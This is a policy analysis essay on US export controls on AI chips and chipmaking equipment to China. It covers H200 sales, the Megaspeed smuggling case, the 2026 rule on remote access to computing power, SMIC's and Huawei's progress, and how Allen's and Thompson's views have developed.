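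In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, so American reluctance doesn't seem to be the reason so few have arrived.

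China issued its own import licences slowly. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Allen warned in October 2022 that Chinese cloud companies might buy 10 per cent more chips than they needed for dozens of data centres abroad and smuggle the surplus home. He also doubted that the Bureau of Industry and Security could catch them. Evading the controls had become much more profitable, and although the bureau's budget had grown, most of the new money was for unrelated duties, such as regulating exports of small firearms.

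The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be around a million chips of that class. This is only one firm's estimate, and the people involved in the trade try to hide it, but if the estimate is even roughly right, the unofficial supply has been far larger than the official supply of H200s.

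The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power for AI and became one of Nvidia's largest customers in South-East Asia. It grew out of the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese games company. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia technology, much of it for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. American officials had been investigating since 2024 whether it helped Chinese customers get restricted chips, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026).

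The Justice Department asked the Commerce Department for the case and now leads a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it obeys American and local law. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites, made its own inquiries and found no reason to believe anyone was diverting its products.

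On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, as Revell (2026) reports in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. It listed seven companies in all, in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and will normally refuse licences for them. The official reason was a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the department did not say any diversion had taken place. The allegation remains unproven, but the case illustrates Allen's complaint about speed, because the blacklisting came about two years after the investigation began and Megaspeed kept buying chips in the meantime.

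### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can use a chip over the internet doesn't have to smuggle one. The October 2022 rules controlled where chips went but barely addressed who used them afterwards. A data centre operator in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a Chinese AI developer without the chips entering China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security moved to end this in November 2026 with a rule that took effect on the 19th. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered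 in China or whose parent company is headquartered there.

The threshold is a combined computing score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. The cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 scored about 32 million, so a Chinese company could not rent an equivalent cluster abroad unless someone obtained a licence. Linked data centres count as one, to stop operators from splitting a large customer's computing across several sites.

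The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing access to American chips. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises companies on these controls, thinks some of the bureau's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged.

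SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled in the first weeks of the rule, a sign of how much they depended on such arrangements. It expects Chinese developers to move more of their training back to China while continuing to run finished models abroad. To train there, they will need more chips in China, whether smuggled, licensed or made domestically.

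## Stopping China from making its own advanced chips

Critics of the ban pointed out that cutting off Nvidia's sales would hand its Chinese customers to local chip designers, who had failed to win them on their own. In his October 2022 CSIS paper, Allen argued that the other three chokeholds would keep those designers from benefiting. A Chinese rival to Nvidia would still need software to design its chips and a foundry to make them. The foundry would need chipmaking machines, and the makers of those machines would need parts.

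### Design software and foreign foundries

Engineers use electronic design automation software to lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip. The market leaders, Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, all have their headquarters in the United States, although Germany's Siemens owns Mentor. Before October 2022, the US government barred about 28 blacklisted Chinese chip design and supercomputing organisations from buying the software.

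A blacklist can't recover software a company has already bought, or stop it from using a pirated copy. The October rules therefore also targeted manufacturing. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foundry anywhere that made an advanced AI chip for a Chinese designer risked losing its supply of American machines. Allen wrote that foundries abroad could not make chips of any kind for the 28 blacklisted organisations, and that the aim was to put those organisations out of business. Similar restrictions had already forced HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, out of the market for several years.

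Allen was surprised that Cambricon, one of China's best AI chip designers, was not on the Entity List. The Commerce Department added Cambricon and YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, on 15 December 2022, the day Thompson published the interview.

These rules work only if a foundry knows whose chips it is making. In TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025), Miller describes a network of shell companies that obtained several million TSMC chips for Huawei before the network was exposed in 2024. Huawei used the chips in its Ascend AI processors, so Ascend's early success depended a good deal on Taiwanese factories that Huawei was not supposed to use.

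The United States tried a broader cut-off of design software in May 2025, when it told the three companies to get licences for sales to China. It dropped the requirement in July as part of a trade truce, after China had restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. China's control over rare earth supplies limited how long the United States could restrict the software.

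### Machines and their parts

A company without access to foreign foundries could still design its chips in China with pirated software and have them made there on older machines. Huawei had already announced such a plan. The administration responded with controls on chipmaking equipment, which set a separate threshold for each of three types of chip.

| Type of chip | Use | Controls start at | Chinese chips since then |
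|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Calculation | 16/14 nm | SMIC: 7 nm |
| DRAM | Short-term memory | 18 nm | CXMT: 16 nm |
| NAND | Long-term storage | 128 layers | YMTC: 232 layers |

The threshold for logic chips depends on transistor design. In a FinFET, the part that carries the current stands up from the silicon like a fin, which makes the current easier to shut off completely. Nearly all logic chips at 16 nm and below use FinFETs or their successor, the gate-all-around transistor, and the rules covered equipment for both. NAND makers fit more storage on a chip by stacking layers of memory cells, so the NAND threshold is based on the number of layers.

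Fabs that already made chips beyond these thresholds, such as those of SMIC and YMTC, also lost access to many less advanced machines, including ones that inspect and measure wafers. Toolmakers' engineers often work inside their customers' fabs, where they give advice and repair machines. Allen expected that without this help or spare parts, the fabs might have to slow or stop production. He thought the United States was trying to close SMIC's 14 nm line and YMTC's most advanced factories. Apple had been considering YMTC as a supplier for iPhones sold in China.

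The last restriction covered components, so a Chinese company that wanted to build its own chipmaking machines would need a licence for many American parts. Allen considered equipment by far the most durable American advantage, because without those parts China would have to repeat seven decades of American work.

Neither SMIC nor YMTC stopped making advanced chips. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see how they were made, found YMTC's 232-layer memory on sale within weeks of the ban. In early 2025 it found 16 nm DRAM from CXMT, China's main DRAM producer. The controls may have reduced how many such chips China could make, but they did not stop its technology from advancing past the thresholds they set.

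### Stockpiling and the allies

Allen said Chinese companies had expected restrictions on equipment and were buying far more than they needed, or as he put it, "everything it can from the store before it closes." He called the controls "fundamentally unilateral" and admitted that the consequences were not yet clear.

Japan and the Netherlands, the other main sources of chipmaking machines, agreed to join in early 2023. Japan's controls took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September, according to KubeDojo's *The Chip War*, and the Dutch extended theirs to more lithography machines a year later. This gave Chinese buyers at least nine months, and nearly two years for some models, to buy the kinds of machines from Japan and the Netherlands that American companies could no longer sell them. They bought heavily, and in the first half of 2024 China accounted for almost half of ASML's machine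 sales.

Allen returned to Stratechery in May 2023, after the allies had agreed to controls but before those controls began. According to the summary on Thompson's *SMIC* page, the two also discussed whether this path could have been avoided.

Another gap was that the rules applied to each fab separately, so a fab that made only older chips could still buy many machines that a more advanced one could not. In October 2024 SemiAnalysis described a bridge that could carry wafers between two SMIC fabs in Shanghai, only one of which was tightly restricted.

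### Huawei's 7-nanometre phone

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm chip made by SMIC. TSMC and Samsung now make their most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. SMIC had only the previous generation of machines, which use 193 nm light. A foundry can draw finer lines with these machines by exposing the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time.

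Each extra exposure takes time and can spoil the chip. Suppose a chip has 20 finely detailed layers and every exposure ruins 1 per cent of the chips. With one exposure per layer, 82 per cent survive, compared with only 45 per cent with four. The Taipei Times (2025) notes that the older machines can produce 7 nm chips, but at a higher cost. Thompson had noted that the Chinese state could afford it.

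The phone did not surprise Thompson. He had written about SMIC's 7 nm process in August 2022, two months before the ban, and in September 2023 he argued that the United States should not overreact. Allen's 2022 paper had put SMIC's most advanced mass production at 14 nm, so it underestimated how far the company had come.

In his analysis of the phone for CSIS, Allen called the chip a "legitimate breakthrough". The first Trump administration had tried to keep Huawei and SMIC from going beyond 10 nm, and both companies had done so anyway. But he thought critics were confusing the controls' failure to achieve all their goals with strategic uselessness. In December 2023 he told The Wire China that the controls were meant to choke China's industry rather than crush it at once. This is a milder goal than the one he described in 2022, when he expected the United States to try to close SMIC's 14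 nm line.

The phone is better evidence about the timing of the controls than about China's ability to replace foreign machines. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, explains in TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025) that SMIC's 7 nm production relied on equipment bought before the controls.

China has made much less progress where it never had the foreign machines. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. Allen told the Senate in December 2025 that Chinese chipmakers might otherwise match or nearly match the world's best, but that SMIC had been stuck at 7 nm for years. Later that month, TechInsights found that SMIC had made a Huawei phone chip with a newer process, but its transistors were much less tightly packed than those on TSMC's 5 nm chips, which went on sale in 2020.

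In the 2024 interview carried by WUOT, Allen said that an EUV machine cost $300 million and had taken more than 20 years to develop. China had bought many other kinds of chipmaking machine, but it had no EUV machine to learn from. He thought China might eventually succeed in building one, but not quickly. PodRocket's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire* discusses reports of a Chinese prototype. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

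### The rules of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration tried to close many of these gaps. It added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including toolmakers and fabs that it linked to Huawei, and extended the controls to 24 more types of equipment and three types of software. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that supplies data to an AI chip. According to Fist, Huawei had already stockpiled this memory.

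The new rules exempted equipment shipped from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. This kept the allies' cooperation but left part of the policy to governments with different laws and different views on how strict the controls should be. *U.S. Allies' Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) treats the limits of allied legal powers as a separate problem.

Thompson interviewed Allen again ten days after the rules came out. According to Stratechery's summary, they discussed "what went wrong previously" and why the United States "needs to accept it already declared silicon war". The argument fits the evidence on stockpiling. Announcing a restriction gives China a reason to replace American technology, and delaying or weakening the restriction also gives China the means to do so.

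### What China makes now

SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.19 billion, 34 per cent more than a year earlier. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese earnings report, gives its capacity as the equivalent of 1.12 million 8-inch wafers a month, of which it used 97.3 per cent. Customers in China provided 90.8 per cent of sales, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

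Most of this growth comes from chips that don't compete with Nvidia's. SMIC earned only about $1,000 per 8-inch wafer on average, while a wafer of leading-edge chips sells for several times as much. Its co-chief executive attributed the strong quarter to "AI-related" products, which included power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. Data centres need all of these, but a fab can make them with older technology.

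Huawei doesn't publish how many AI chips it makes. Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 that year. In September 2026 Huawei said it would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips as it targets*, 2026). The version for training will arrive three quarters earlier than planned, but Huawei admitted it cannot make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

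The new chips will still trail Nvidia's best. Huawei is trying to make up the difference by connecting more chips in large clusters and developing its own memory, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei's 2025 CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, while Nvidia's comparable system has 72. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's but used about four times the electricity.

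Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia. He was responding to Jensen Huang's claim that China was "nanoseconds behind". Both men have an interest in the answer, since McGuire served in the administration that wrote the controls and Huang wanted permission to sell. Huawei's admission about supply supports McGuire's view for now. The company's problem has shifted from customers, the obstacle in the critics' account of 2022, to making enough chips, which is where Allen expected the other chokeholds to work.

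Chinese toolmakers have also gained from the controls. In 2024 revenue grew by 35 per cent to about 30 billion yuan at Naura, the largest, and by 45 per cent to about 9 billion yuan at AMEC, which specialises in etching. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Allen's critics were right that a protected market would help Chinese companies, but they had made the argument about chip designers, and the effect may prove more important for toolmakers.

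### Taiwan

Thompson worried most about war. In Stratechery's *Chips and China* he argued that the prospect of destroying TSMC's fabs helped to deter China from invading Taiwan as long as it needed their chips. "If those chips are cut off," he asked, "then what use is TSMC to China?" China would then have less to lose from a war, and by destroying the fabs it could do great damage to the United States, which would still depend on Taiwan.

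The ban still lets Chinese companies that are not on the Entity List order ordinary chips from TSMC, and they provide about a tenth of its revenue. It is also unclear how much chips would affect a Chinese decision to invade Taiwan. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, considers Taiwan's chip industry a weak incentive for an invasion. Thompson's argument is about deterrence rather than the temptation to seize the fabs, but it has a similar weakness. If China's leaders would fight over Taiwan for political reasons, losing some chips may not deter them.

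Allen's 2022 paper does not consider this risk. It describes Taiwan as a major chip producer whose government had promised that its companies would comply.

### Older chips

Thompson and Allen agreed more closely about older chips. The October rules did not restrict this business, and Thompson understood why. Older fabs in China used American machines, and China provided around a third of most toolmakers' revenue. Cutting those fabs off would have deprived American consumers of many products and American toolmakers of research money. But Thompson estimated that by 2022 China made more than 35 per cent of chips above 45 nm and nearly 30 per cent of those between 28 and 45 nm. If its share kept rising, an attack on Taiwan would leave the United States short of basic chips that China could make for itself.

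Allen gave the same warning in commercial terms, saying that if China couldn't make the most advanced chips, it might try to gain leverage over the older ones used in washing machines, cars, aircraft and infrastructure. Makers of cars and aircraft are reluctant to replace a chip that has passed long safety tests. China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity, counting foreign-owned plants there, had risen from 9 per cent in 2011 to 16 per cent in 2021, mostly in older technology. Four days after publishing the interview, Thompson wrote that China was increasing its focus on older chips.

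Beijing used this leverage in October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. It blocked exports from the company's plant in China, and within weeks Honda was cutting production in North America. SMIC's figures are also consistent with this leverage, as chips for industry and cars rose from 11.9 to 19.3 per cent of its wafer revenue in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

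### How Thompson changed his mind

In October 2022 Thompson had thought the ban logical but risky, and a year later he was still writing about how it could succeed. By 25 February 2025, in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, he wanted to end much of it. He proposed three changes:

- Let Chinese companies, including Huawei, buy Nvidia's best chips and have their own designs made at TSMC.
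- Close the loopholes in the equipment controls, which he called "mostly a failure".
- Subsidise American fabs for older chips.

Both the sales and the equipment controls were meant to make China depend on Taiwan again, although the proposals look contradictory. If Huawei could use TSMC, it would send less work to SMIC, and without foreign machines SMIC would find it harder to improve. Selling Nvidia chips would also keep Chinese developers on CUDA. Thompson accepted that this would "unleash China in terms of AI", but thought DeepSeek's success had made a complete cut-off look much less achievable.

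He also thought success would be dangerous. China had a reason to delay any move on Taiwan while its relative strength was growing, but it would have a reason to act sooner if it expected the United States to gain a decisive military advantage from AI. In March 2026, he said on TBPN, a technology talk show, that if America had extremely powerful AI and China did not, China's best move would be to bomb TSMC "out of existence". He acknowledged that living in Taiwan for nearly two decades had made him biased.

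By then he was proposing to sell China chips "a generation or two behind" instead of the best ones, though he still wanted Chinese companies to have access to TSMC. This was closer to American policy, since Washington had approved sales of the H200 two months earlier.

Allen and Thompson both wanted tighter equipment controls and disagreed mainly about finished chips. Thompson wanted China to depend on foreign chips, while Allen thought China would buy them and keep building replacements. Since 2025, Beijing has discouraged companies from buying the H20 and been slow to let in the H200, which supports Allen's view and means Washington can't restore China's dependence simply by offering to sell. Huawei's secret orders from TSMC support Thompson's view, because they show that a Chinese company will choose the superior foundry when it can get access.

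In November 2026 Thompson returned to his long-term fear that China would catch up. In an essay collected in *2026.46* (Thompson and Sharp, 2026), he observed that American voters were blocking data centres while China had plenty of electricity and could build more. China could already make up for weaker chips by using more power. Once it also learned to make leading-edge chips, he wrote, its advantage might be "insurmountable".
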